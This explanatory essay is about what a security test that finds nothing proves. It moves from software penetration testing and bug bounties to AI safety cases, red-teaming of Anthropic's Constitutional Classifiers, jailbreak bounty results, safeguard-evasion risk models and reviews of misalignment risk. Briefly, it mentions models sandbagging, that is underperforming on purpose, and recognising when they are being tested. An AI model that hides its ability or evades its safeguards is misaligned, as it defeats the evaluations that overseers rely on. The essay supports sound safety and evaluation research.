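The 15 hours on Tolven gave a clean result that, unusually, can be checked against other searches. Austin compared four techniques on the same two systems. In exploratory testing, people attack the system by instinct and experience. Systematic testing follows a written plan, here 137 tests from an earlier study. In automated penetration testing, a tool sends attacks to the running system, and in static analysis, a tool reads the source code.

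| Technique | Flaws in Tolven | Hours | Flaws in OpenEMR | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing | 0 | 15 | 12 | 30 |
| Systematic testing | 37 | 67 | 63 | 67 |
| Automated penetration testing | 22 | 1 | 710 | 10 |
| Static analysis | 50 | 18 | 1,321 | 40 |

The hours are human working time. For the two automated techniques, they cover sorting real flaws from false alarms. In Tolven, 98% of the static analysis alerts were false alarms. For systematic testing, 60 of the 67 hours went into developing the method and the plan.

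Some of the flaws the exploratory test missed were minor. Two-thirds of the systematic test's finds across both systems were gaps in the audit logs, which record who did what. But static analysis of Tolven found 28 cross-site scripting flaws and five that let an attacker alter a database query, and exploratory testing had found both types in OpenEMR. The exploratory test of Tolven missed all 33, which suggests, by the rule of three, that it had at most about a 9% chance of finding each one. The figure is rough because the flaws resemble each other and so aren't independent trials, and because the researchers confirmed many of them by reading code rather than by attacking the system.

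The techniques found mostly different flaws. Of the 1,371 flaws that static analysis found in the two systems, exploratory testing also found five, automated penetration testing five and systematic testing six. Applying capture-recapture to static analysis and automated testing would give an estimate of about 200,000 flaws in 744,000 lines of code, or one every four lines. That total is absurd because the formula fails badly when two methods are good at finding different flaws.

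Counting rules may also have inflated it. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) suspect that the earlier work counted each correct alert from the automated tool as a separate flaw. When they repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code, automated penetration testing produced 787 correct alerts for 23 distinct flaws.

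| Technique, on OpenMRS | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Found by no other technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic testing | 37 | 32 | 11 |
| Exploratory testing | 185 | 165 | 157 |
| Automated penetration testing | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Static analysis | 823 | 142 | 822 |

Only one technique found each of 97% of the 1,033 distinct flaws. A single flaw turned up with all four.

Exploratory testing had found nothing in Tolven, but in OpenMRS it found more of the severe flaws than any other technique, probably mainly because 62 students tested OpenMRS and one person tested Tolven. Elder and colleagues calculate that the OpenMRS group, including three researchers, found 2.85 flaws per person, compared with 1.33 for the six people who tested OpenEMR. (They count eight flaws in that earlier test, but Austin's thesis lists 12, which would make it two per person.) The systems differ too, so the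 comparison can't separate the testers' skill from how flawed the software was. How a team organises its work may also matter, since *The Industrial Age of Hacking* offers evidence that teams find bugs more effectively when they search broadly first. So a client who knows only that a test was "exploratory" knows very little about its detection probability.

### What each new searcher adds

Bug bounties let anyone join the search. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, studied three years of rewards for flaws in two browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. These flaws made up 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Most people who earned a reward earned only one, which means much of the benefit came from having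 many searchers rather than a few prolific ones.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on the bounty platform HackerOne. The number of rewarded finds grew as $h^{1.10}$, where $h$ is the number of researchers in a programme, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many finds. Each researcher soon ran out of finds in any one programme. The frequency of a researcher's $k$-th find fell as $k^{-1.85}$, so first finds were about 70 times as common as tenth finds. Maillart and colleagues conclude that researchers complement each other because they have different skills and habits. This agrees with Brady and colleagues' theory, in which a new tester acts like a new environment for the software.

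The exponent of 1.10 probably overstates what a newcomer adds. The data consist of rewards, so they appear to exclude researchers who found nothing. If every researcher counted has at least one find, the total number of finds is almost certain to rise with the number of researchers. Programmes with more flaws may also attract more researchers. The rapid decline in each person's finds is better evidence for bringing in new researchers, although people may stop because another programme pays better rather than because they have run out of ideas.

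Maillart and colleagues' own figures suggest that this happens. A researcher's expected payoff from a further find falls within one programme but rises slowly across all programmes, which gives researchers a reason to move. In the simplest version of their analysis, each new programme was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month. Reports to a typical programme fell as $t^{-0.4}$ after its launch, so the weekly rate after 100 weeks was still 16% of the first week's rate, whereas the $k/t$ law would give 1%. Newcomers and changes to the software may both have kept the reports coming.

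### What an observation can refute

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) starts from the familiar point that a break-in can prove a system insecure, but no observation can prove it secure. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a system is insecure.

Herley extends this to advice about defensive measures. Let $Y$ be the set of systems that will never suffer a bad outcome, and $X$ the set of systems that use some measure. If the measure is sufficient for security, every member of $X$ belongs to $Y$, so one break-in at a system in $X$ refutes the claim of sufficiency. If the measure is necessary, every member of $Y$ belongs to $X$. Refuting that requires finding a system that doesn't use the measure and will never suffer a bad outcome, but no observation can show that a system will never suffer one. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer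 for 15 years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim that safe passwords must be longer.

Security rules accumulate when nobody can refute them. For example, someone with 100 accounts who follows the advice to use a different random password for each would have to remember about 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of π. A client faces a similar problem after a penetration test finds nothing, because nobody can disprove a consultant's claim that serious flaws remain. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, the security expert Gary McGraw calls such tests a "badness-o-meter", with a scale that runs from "your security sucks" to "we don't know".

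One reply is that security is a matter of degree. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) argued that one can still compare systems, and that "insecure" means little until one asks "insecure to whom, your neighbor or the NSA?" Herley accepts comparisons if they predict a difference in outcomes. But failing to find a difference rarely shows that there is none. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to follow millions of users for several years to see whether a security measure helps.

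*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Karl Popper held for scientific theories and Imre Lakatos for mathematical theorems. This is compatible with Herley's argument, because a successful attack can refute the claim that a system's defences are sufficient. It also explains why failed attacks have some value if they were serious attempts to refute that claim.

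A further reply, and the most useful one for clean results, is that an observation can make a claim less likely without refuting it. That may be enough to change a decision. Herley's argument doesn't rule this out, but it shows why the detection probability needs its own evidence.

Herley also explains that an untestable claim can be made testable by stating the conditions under which it should make a difference. "This system is insecure" has no time limit, but it can be replaced with "Two experienced testers with user accounts and the source code will read another patient's record within 300 hours", which a clean test refutes for those two testers.

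### Planted flaws, logs and fresh teams

The most direct way to measure a test's detection probability is to plant flaws and count how many the testers find. If they find 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. A narrower interval requires many more flaws. If the testers find all $n$ planted flaws, the owner can be 95% confident that the detection probability is at least $d$ when $d^n$ is 5% or less. Showing a detection probability of at least 90% therefore requires 29 planted flaws, at least 95% requires 59, and at least 99% requires 299.

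Few owners would plant 299 flaws in one system, but toolmakers and their customers can run such trials on collections of test programs. Conference notes from around 2011 on Mozilla's wiki describe one such trial. The average tool tried to cover eight of 13 classes of weakness and found about 22% of the flaws in those classes, or about 14% of all the flaws if the classes were equally large. The two most common results were that no tool found a flaw and that exactly one did.

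Planted flaws measure the detection of real ones only if they are about equally hard to find. Short test programs may be easier than a large system, and people who plant flaws will mostly plant the kinds they know about. They can also make them too hard to find, like the trap door in Multics. An alternative is to give testers an old version of the software and see which of its since-repaired flaws they find. Those flaws are real, but somebody has already found them, so the hardest ones are missing, and testers may remember the published details. (Researchers who plant hidden behaviours in AI models face similar problems.)

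A log of the testers' work makes a clean result easier to interpret, particularly if it records the hours spent on each component, the attacks they tried and the parts they never reached. Someone who believes a certain flaw takes about 100 hours to find can then check whether the testers spent 300 hours or three on the component where it would be. Recorded times also make it possible to compare tests. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?* (2007) suggested giving testers of known skill a fixed goal and timing them. If they reach it in 30 minutes now and need 20 hours six months later, the defences have probably improved, especially as the testers already know the system by then.

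The medical records studies and the bounty data both support giving a second test to different people using a different technique. After static analysis of OpenMRS, exploratory testing would have found 184 more flaws, nearly all of them severe. A second static analysis tool would also have found new flaws, but it would have missed most of those 184.

### The price of a vulnerability

An owner can also offer a reward to anyone who breaks the system. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposes using such rewards to measure a system's "cost to break", the lowest expected cost at which anyone could discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. If that cost is $1,000, the system is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants a profit, as long as the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

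Rewards are meant to set both an upper and a lower bound on this cost. If a company pays $5,000 for a working exploit of a rival's product, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the rival's product costs at most $5,000 to break. To set a lower bound for its own product, the company offers a reward for every new vulnerability and fixes those reported until the reports stop. Schechter argues that anyone able to find another for less than the reward would have claimed it.

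Schechter also suggests starting with a low reward and raising it over time, so that the company doesn't overpay for easy flaws. If one tester can find the next flaw for $2,000 and another can find it for $3,000, the first risks losing the reward by waiting until it reaches $3,000. The reward paid for the most recent flaws is then an estimate of the cost to break.

A single sale is enough to set the upper bound, but the lower bound depends on whether many strangers decide to search. They don't know whether there is a flaw to find or whether somebody else will report it first. *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* models a bounty as a contest in which people of differing ability decide whether the search is worth the effort. Suppose a flaw takes $5,000 worth of work to find, and a searcher expects a 10% chance of getting paid. The search is worthwhile only if the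 reward is above $50,000, so a $20,000 reward could go unclaimed for years even though the flaw costs only $5,000 to find.

Some people who could claim the reward may also prefer to keep the flaw secret. A criminal or an intelligence agency that expects to gain $1 million from a break-in has no reason to report the flaw for $20,000. Schechter's argument applies only to buyers who would pay less than the reward.

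Raising the reward may bring in few additional reports. Sridhar and Ng (2021) estimated how the number of valid reports on HackerOne responds to the reward, and according to Agyemang's summary, the elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2 at the median, so doubling the reward brings in only 7% to 15% more reports. This estimate describes typical programmes and may not apply to a very large prize for a single break-in. Still, an unclaimed reward of $100,000 is probably not ten times as reassuring as an unclaimed $10,000.

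Vendors have an interest in treating a lack of reported flaws as proof that a product is secure. *Hacker Challenges Are an Extremely Poor Testing Technique*, an article in eWeek, describes companies that put a product online and invite the public to attack it. If nobody succeeds, they can advertise the product as unbeaten. An unclaimed reward is better evidence if the owner can show that capable people searched, how long they spent and what access they had. The owner could also plant a harmless flaw and pay whoever reports it, to check that somebody is looking.

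### Paying for fixes

The economic case for penetration testing doesn't depend on clean results, because when testers break in, the owner learns about a flaw and can repair it. Herley writes that organisations have long lists of recommended defences and no good way to rank them. A successful attack helps with this by showing that one specific gap matters and roughly how much effort it takes to exploit.

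Suppose an owner has five defences, each of which costs $20,000 to strengthen, and knows that one is weak but not which. Strengthening all five costs $100,000. A $15,000 test has an 80% chance of identifying the weak one. If it does, the owner spends $35,000 in total. If the test finds nothing, the owner strengthens all five and spends $115,000, $15,000 more than without the test. The average cost with the test is $51,000, about half the cost without it.

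Böhme and Moore (2010) analyse security investment with a more general model of this kind, in which the weakest link determines whether an attack succeeds. In such a model, a defender can pay for penetration testing to get information before spending money on defences. Under the model's assumptions, a defender who has started testing should continue until the system reaches a secure state, and testing almost always increases the protection gained per dollar. However, the opponent in this version is chance rather than an attacker who adapts, and a real defender can't observe when the system is secure, only that the testers have stopped finding ways in.

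Bounties can be cheap for similar reasons. SecurityWeek reports that, in Finifter and colleagues' analysis, reward programmes were between two and hundreds of times as cost-effective as hiring expert researchers. This is partly because the vendor pays outsiders only for the flaws they find, not for unsuccessful searches. That suits a vendor that wants flaws to fix, but it makes a lack of reports harder to interpret, because nobody has to record the hours spent finding nothing.

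## How red-team results are used in AI safety cases

An AI company that wants to release a powerful model can use a safety case to argue that the risk of someone doing harm with it is acceptably low, though it can't prove that nobody will. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date until they retire the system. When the evidence comes from red-teaming, the value of a test that finds no problems depends on which claim it has to support.

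### Three claims that need different tests

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) distinguish three arguments a developer can make: that the model can't do the harmful thing (inability), that safeguards stop people from getting the model to do it (control), or that the model won't do it of its own accord (trustworthiness).

| Claim | What the testers try to do | What their failure has to mean |
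|---|---|---|
| The model can't do it | Get the harmful work out of a model without safeguards | Nobody else could get it out either, even with better tools |
| Safeguards stop people from getting it to | Get past the safeguards | Real attackers would also fail, or would give up first |
| The model won't do it of its own accord | Find a situation in which the model misbehaves | The model also behaves well in situations nobody tried, and when it isn't being tested |

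A clean red-team result for one claim is hardly any evidence for a safety case's other claims. If testers spend thousands of hours failing to get weapons advice from a model, the model may still have the knowledge and be held back only by its safeguards. The result also doesn't show that the model would never sabotage its developer's code.

The simplest safety argument about misuse is that the model is unable to do the harmful thing, so no safeguards are needed. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers mostly relied on this argument. Once a model has the capability, the argument has to rest on the safeguards, and the search for ways around them becomes central.

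### A template for arguing that a model can't do it

Goemans and colleagues' template concerns cyberattacks. Its top claim is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk, and each step replaces a broad claim with a narrower, testable one.

The developer begins with risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer should cover at least the easiest ways of doing harm, because an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so the template relies on monitoring after release for those.

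The developer next chooses proxy tasks, which are safe to run and should predict performance in a real attack. In this case they are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a target system. The developer sets the threshold at the score of a "cybersecurity apprentice", one level above a non-expert. If the model doesn't help a non-expert reach that score, the developer concludes that it wouldn't help a non-expert perform at the apprentice level in a real attack.

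The low score corresponds to a penetration test that finds nothing, and it could be misleading if the evaluators didn't bring out the model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until further effort brings little gain. They also considered sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose, but thought it very unlikely for the models of the time. They list other "defeaters", or ways the argument could fail, such as a developer under commercial pressure choosing tasks that the model is bad at, or a hostile state having better training data than the evaluators.

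Several claims in the template have no evidence. Goemans and colleagues assume that they have identified every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks and every important reason for a misleadingly low score. They acknowledge this and call uncertainty over completeness perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contains an earlier sketch of an inability case and warns that such a case might be neither sufficient nor sound.

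The example is now out of date because AI models have improved. By late 2025, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models that searched Firefox in 2026 were well beyond that level. Developers of leading models can no longer claim that their models are below apprentice level, but they could still use the template with a higher threshold.

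### Turning red-team effort into an estimate of risk

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) consider a hypothetical developer whose model could help somebody cause large-scale harm, so the developer cannot argue that the model lacks the ability. They describe how the developer could use red-teaming to estimate the yearly risk from novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

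Experts write a set of harmful requests that a malicious user would need the model to fulfil. Red-team members try to get answers from the safeguarded model, and the developer records how many requests each member has got it to fulfil over time. A grader compares the answers with those of the same model without safeguards. The developer tells testers when it would have banned their accounts, without actually banning them, and adds the time a real user would lose to a ban to their recorded time.

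From these records, the developer estimates $E(r)$, the time needed to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests. Let $f_T(t)$ be the distribution of the time that people are willing to spend on an attempt, and $p(t)$ the chance that somebody who spends time $t$ succeeds. With $a$ attempts a year and an average damage of $D$ per success, the expected yearly damage is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

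The developer calculates $R$ for a world without the model and for one with the safeguarded model. The difference is the risk that the model adds. (In the paper's formula for the world without the model, the success curve is that of the unprotected model, apparently a misprint.)

Safeguards affect $R$ only by costing attackers time. Somebody who makes $Q$ requests a day needs $r/Q$ days for $r$ requests to an unprotected model, and $r/Q + E(r)$ days with safeguards in the way. They make the same progress in both cases, so

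$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q),$$

where "pre" and "post" mean before and after the developer adds safeguards.

As a made-up example, suppose 40 people a year make an attempt, and half of those still trying give up every 50 days. Anyone who finishes the work has a 1% chance of success. The work takes 400 days without AI and 100 days with an unprotected model.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected successes a year | Added by the model |
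|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 400 | 1/256 | 0.002 | – |
| Unprotected model | 100 | 1/4 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| Safeguards that cost 50 days | 150 | 1/8 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| Safeguards that cost 200 days | 300 | 1/64 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

In a model by Clymer and colleagues, safeguards that take an attacker 50 days to bypass roughly halve the added risk, and safeguards that take 200 days remove about 95% of it. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but they think an uncertain model is generally better than none.

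This method gives a better-founded estimate when some testers succeed and the developer knows how long they took than when every tester fails. If no tester fulfils any request in 40 hours, evading the safeguards probably takes longer than 40 hours, but the test doesn't show whether it takes 50 or 5,000. The developer has to extrapolate from a success rate that stayed at zero throughout the test.

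### The step from testers to attackers

Clymer and colleagues set out the whole argument as a tree of numbered claims. Most of the red-teaming claims are about the test itself: the requests must represent what attackers would ask, the tested safeguards must be no stronger than the real ones, and the model must behave as it would after release. One claim about the people doing the testing is that individual red-teamers are, on average, more competent than individual novice attackers, competitively resourced and well motivated.

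This step treats the time testers needed as the minimum time attackers will need. If attackers need less time, the recorded hours may be accurate and still have no bearing on the risk.

To support its safety case, the hypothetical developer hires testers with a record of evading safeguards, pays them well for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. It also gives them at least as much information about the system as attackers would have. Apart from routine repairs, the developer doesn't train the safeguards on the testers' queries, because the safeguards might then become unusually good at stopping those particular testers.

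The claim's weakness is that it compares individuals. After release, many people search at once, and only one of them has to find and publish a method that novices can copy. Clymer and colleagues address this problem by having the developer's red team keep working after release and look for methods online and on black markets. If the estimated risk is heading for the limit, the developer repairs the safeguards or restricts access within a month. In their example simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit after the safeguards failed completely. A month would be too slow if an attacker needed only a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case open.

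The argument also assumes that the safeguards stay in place, but red-teaming a safeguard can't show that it is running everywhere it should be. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about that report, reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, and retroactively worsened its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk.

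### The record of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have an unusually full public record, including failures. They are separate models that monitor users' questions and the guarded model's answers, and block prohibited material. They are mainly meant to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. One harmful answer is less of a worry because a novice would need many for a long technical project.

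*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month bounty on a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports got all ten questions answered, though nine got more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report got more than five.

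The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is the cautious end of an estimate. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues based it on usage logs calibrated against participants' own reports, and they warn that it may be too high.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. A system that refuses nearly everything is easy to secure. Sharma and colleagues also set aside one apparent universal jailbreak because it came from a deployment error rather than the classifiers. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a safety case covers the whole system, and an attacker can exploit a failure in any part of it.

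The team then built a version that covered chemical weapons and increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The public challenge of February 2025 also covered chemical weapons, so it probably used a similar system. The challenge had eight questions and was open to anyone for a week. The results are on Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares the paper's title.

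| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Got every question answered | Nobody | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, and 1 borderline |

All 339 got past the first question, so the count seems to leave out people who didn't. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants did in the last two days, and Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000.

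Anthropic points out that real attacks would be harder. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally watch for suspicious users and fix weaknesses.

The jailbreak shouldn't have been very surprising even if the two systems had been equally strong. By the rule of three, 4,720 hours without a jailbreak are compatible with a rate as high as one every 1,600 hours or so, or about two in the 3,700 hours of the challenge. Under Littlewood and Strigini's flat prior, the chance of at least one was 3,700/(4,720 + 3,700), or 44%. The two results therefore don't show that the more practical version was weaker, though it may well have been.

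### Four later versions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four versions of a classifier safeguard. The "last-generation" system checks questions and answers separately, while the exchange classifier reads each answer together with its question. In the two-stage system, a classifier that needs little compute passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. The production system uses a detector that needs very little compute and reads the guarded model's internal activity. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, and a universal jailbreak is one that did so for all eight.

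| Version | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Testers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks of the last-generation system. The one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The production system refused only 0.05% of real traffic, so its result, unlike the prototype's, applies to a system people can use.

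Cunningham and colleagues call the production system the most robust of the four, but the counts are too small to establish that. If it had been exactly as easy to break as the two-stage system, testers would have found one vulnerability or none in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. The evidence that the newer designs as a group improved on the last generation is better. If all four systems had been equally hard to break, testers would have found 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities in the last-generation system less than 5% of the time.

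The two-stage system is the most instructive case. Its bounty produced no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty found some in the same version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The difference must come from who was searching and how, because the safeguard was the same. The production system was tested with the same kind of bounty, and its 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak are still compatible with a rate of one every 580 hours.

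### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests many companies' safeguards, reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold. Computer Weekly describes an increase from minutes to several hours across several generations of models. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that protection still varies between companies.

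The time red-teamers need to bypass a safeguard is more useful than a test that finds nothing, because it measures effort and can go straight into a model like that of Clymer and colleagues. Its effect on the estimated risk depends on how much other work the attack requires. In the invented example, an attacker who needs 100 days of work and spends one extra day finding a universal jailbreak is only about 1% less likely to persist. Raising the bypass time from minutes to hours would barely change the estimate.

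Novices would probably take much longer than the institute's experts, and bans and repairs would slow them further. But if novices can copy a method that an expert has published, the relevant time is how long one expert takes to find it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The claim that a model won't cause harm of its own accord is newer in published safety arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low".

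Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which contains the newer rating, combines all three kinds of claim. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (inability), that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. Misalignment here means pursuing aims the developer didn't intend. Anthropic notes, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that some misalignment may appear only in circumstances that are hard to find.

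Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

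In Bayesian terms, they accepted that catastrophe was unlikely but doubted that the tests would detect a problem if there was one. Their agreement depended mostly on a prior judgement about the model's capability, so it may not apply to a stronger model, even one that passes the same tests.

The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

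METR has similarly distinguished a conclusion from the case for it when assessing a different risk, that AI will automate research and development. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the report's February 2026 edition didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

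### Why developers use this evidence anyway

Developers can reasonably rely on red-teaming as long as they don't treat it as proof. An attack that fails on a guarded model is more informative if the same attack works on an unguarded one. Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on one model with and without classifiers guarding it. The success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, which shows that the attacks could work and that the classifiers stopped most of them. The comparison covers only attacks that somebody had already thought of, or variations on them.

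Imperfect safeguards may also be enough when an attacker needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues note that their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If a project needs 20 such answers and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting each, the chance of getting all 20 is $0.6^{20}$, or about 0.004%. Their version of this model, which also gives some credit for partial answers, suggests that safeguards could reduce the help a novice gets by several orders of magnitude.

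The paper presents the model only as an illustration, because it treats the steps as independent and equally difficult. The paper's data show that the questions weren't equally difficult, since more than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest and only four contained an answer to the hardest. The independence assumption matters more, because an attacker with a universal jailbreak can get all 20 answers at once. The small probability therefore holds only if nobody finds one.

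Unlike the makers of Multics, the developer of a hosted model can also watch for attacks, change the safeguards for every user within days and, if necessary, withdraw access. Clymer and colleagues use continuing red-teaming to guide these responses by tracking how the risk is changing. Being able to respond this quickly makes "penetrate and patch" a more sensible policy than it was in the 1970s, provided that the developer notices new attacks and can fix the safeguards before harm occurs. Patching doesn't help once a company has published a model's weights, because people can then run their own copies.

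### Stating confidence in a safety case

Readers of a safety case need to know how sure its writers are of its claims. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as either true or false, but they suggest that later versions give each claim a probability and use these to calculate the probability of the top claim.

Confidence in a safety case's top claim can be much lower than confidence in each of the claims that support it. Suppose the top claim depends on ten others, and the developer is 95% confident in each. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them hold is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. To guarantee 95% confidence in the top claim however the ten are related, the developer would need 99.5% confidence in each. These figures describe confidence in the argument, and the system may still be safe if one of the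 claims is wrong.

Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to assess confidence in an inability argument about cyber misuse using an existing method, Assurance 2.0. They found confidence hard to quantify, but trying to do so can improve the safety case because people have to look closely at each claim. They also propose a way for developers to decide which defeaters to investigate first, and ways to explain the remaining doubt to executives who have to approve a release.

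For the lowest-level claims, which rest directly on evidence, Barrett and colleagues suggest a Delphi method, in which experts normally give separate estimates, see each other's reasons and revise. In their version, language models play all the experts, so that others can rerun the process and inspect the reasoning. This does not necessarily make the estimates more accurate, because several copies of one model, like testing teams with the same habits, may overlook the same things. Their agreement would then make the developer more confident than the evidence justifies.

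## Estimating AI failures that red-teamers did not see

Red-teamers try thousands of inputs on a model that may receive billions once it is released. Even if none of their attacks succeed, the developer needs to estimate how often the model will fail in use. The formulas for software only partly help, because several rely on properties that AI models don't have.

### Why a model's failures are hard to count

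Formulas that treat a test as a sample, such as the rule of three, apply unchanged to AI models if the test inputs are drawn at random from the model's real traffic, but formulas that count flaws don't carry over as directly.

A software vulnerability is usually in particular lines of code, so two people can check whether they have found the same one. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts together, and nobody can identify the faulty ones. Suppose red-teamers find 20 prompts that get forbidden advice by putting the request in a story. These could count as 20 failures or one. Capture-recapture and the limit $N_0/t$ both need a count of failures, so for a model their results depend on how somebody chose to group the prompts. Estimating how often the model fails on a given kind of input makes more sense than estimating how many flaws it has left.

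Repairs are also less predictable. In the theory of depletion, each repair removes one flaw and leaves the others alone. Developers often repair a model by training it on inputs that caused failures (adversarial training), which may stop a whole class of attacks or only close variants of the ones they used. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that this protection generally transfers only weakly from one search method to another. After such a repair, the original red team may find nothing more, which looks like depletion, while a team using another method finds failures almost as fast as before.

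Failures can also return, because further training can change a model's behaviour on any input. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that filtering the training data of protein models was an effective safeguard but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", which is further training on a smaller data set. A retrained model has no equivalent of the old code that Ozment and Schechter followed in OpenBSD, so a discovery curve across several versions of a model has no fixed total to approach.

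Most models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can elicit a refusal on one try and a forbidden answer on the next. If a prompt elicits a forbidden answer once in 1,000 tries on average, red-teamers need to try it about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The discovery rate therefore depends on how often they repeat each prompt as well as on how many prompts they try. If a developer retests a known attack after a repair and gets a single refusal, that is very weak evidence that the repair worked.

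### Forecasting from near misses

The same randomness lets testers learn from failed attacks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that each produced a refusal may have elicitation probabilities of one in a billion and one in 50, and the second is a near miss.

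Researchers can estimate the probability that a query produces a harmful answer by sampling hundreds of answers. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, so for one specific harmful sentence, researchers can multiply the probabilities of its successive parts. This takes less computation than sampling and gives the sentence's probability, however small, even if the model never writes it during testing.

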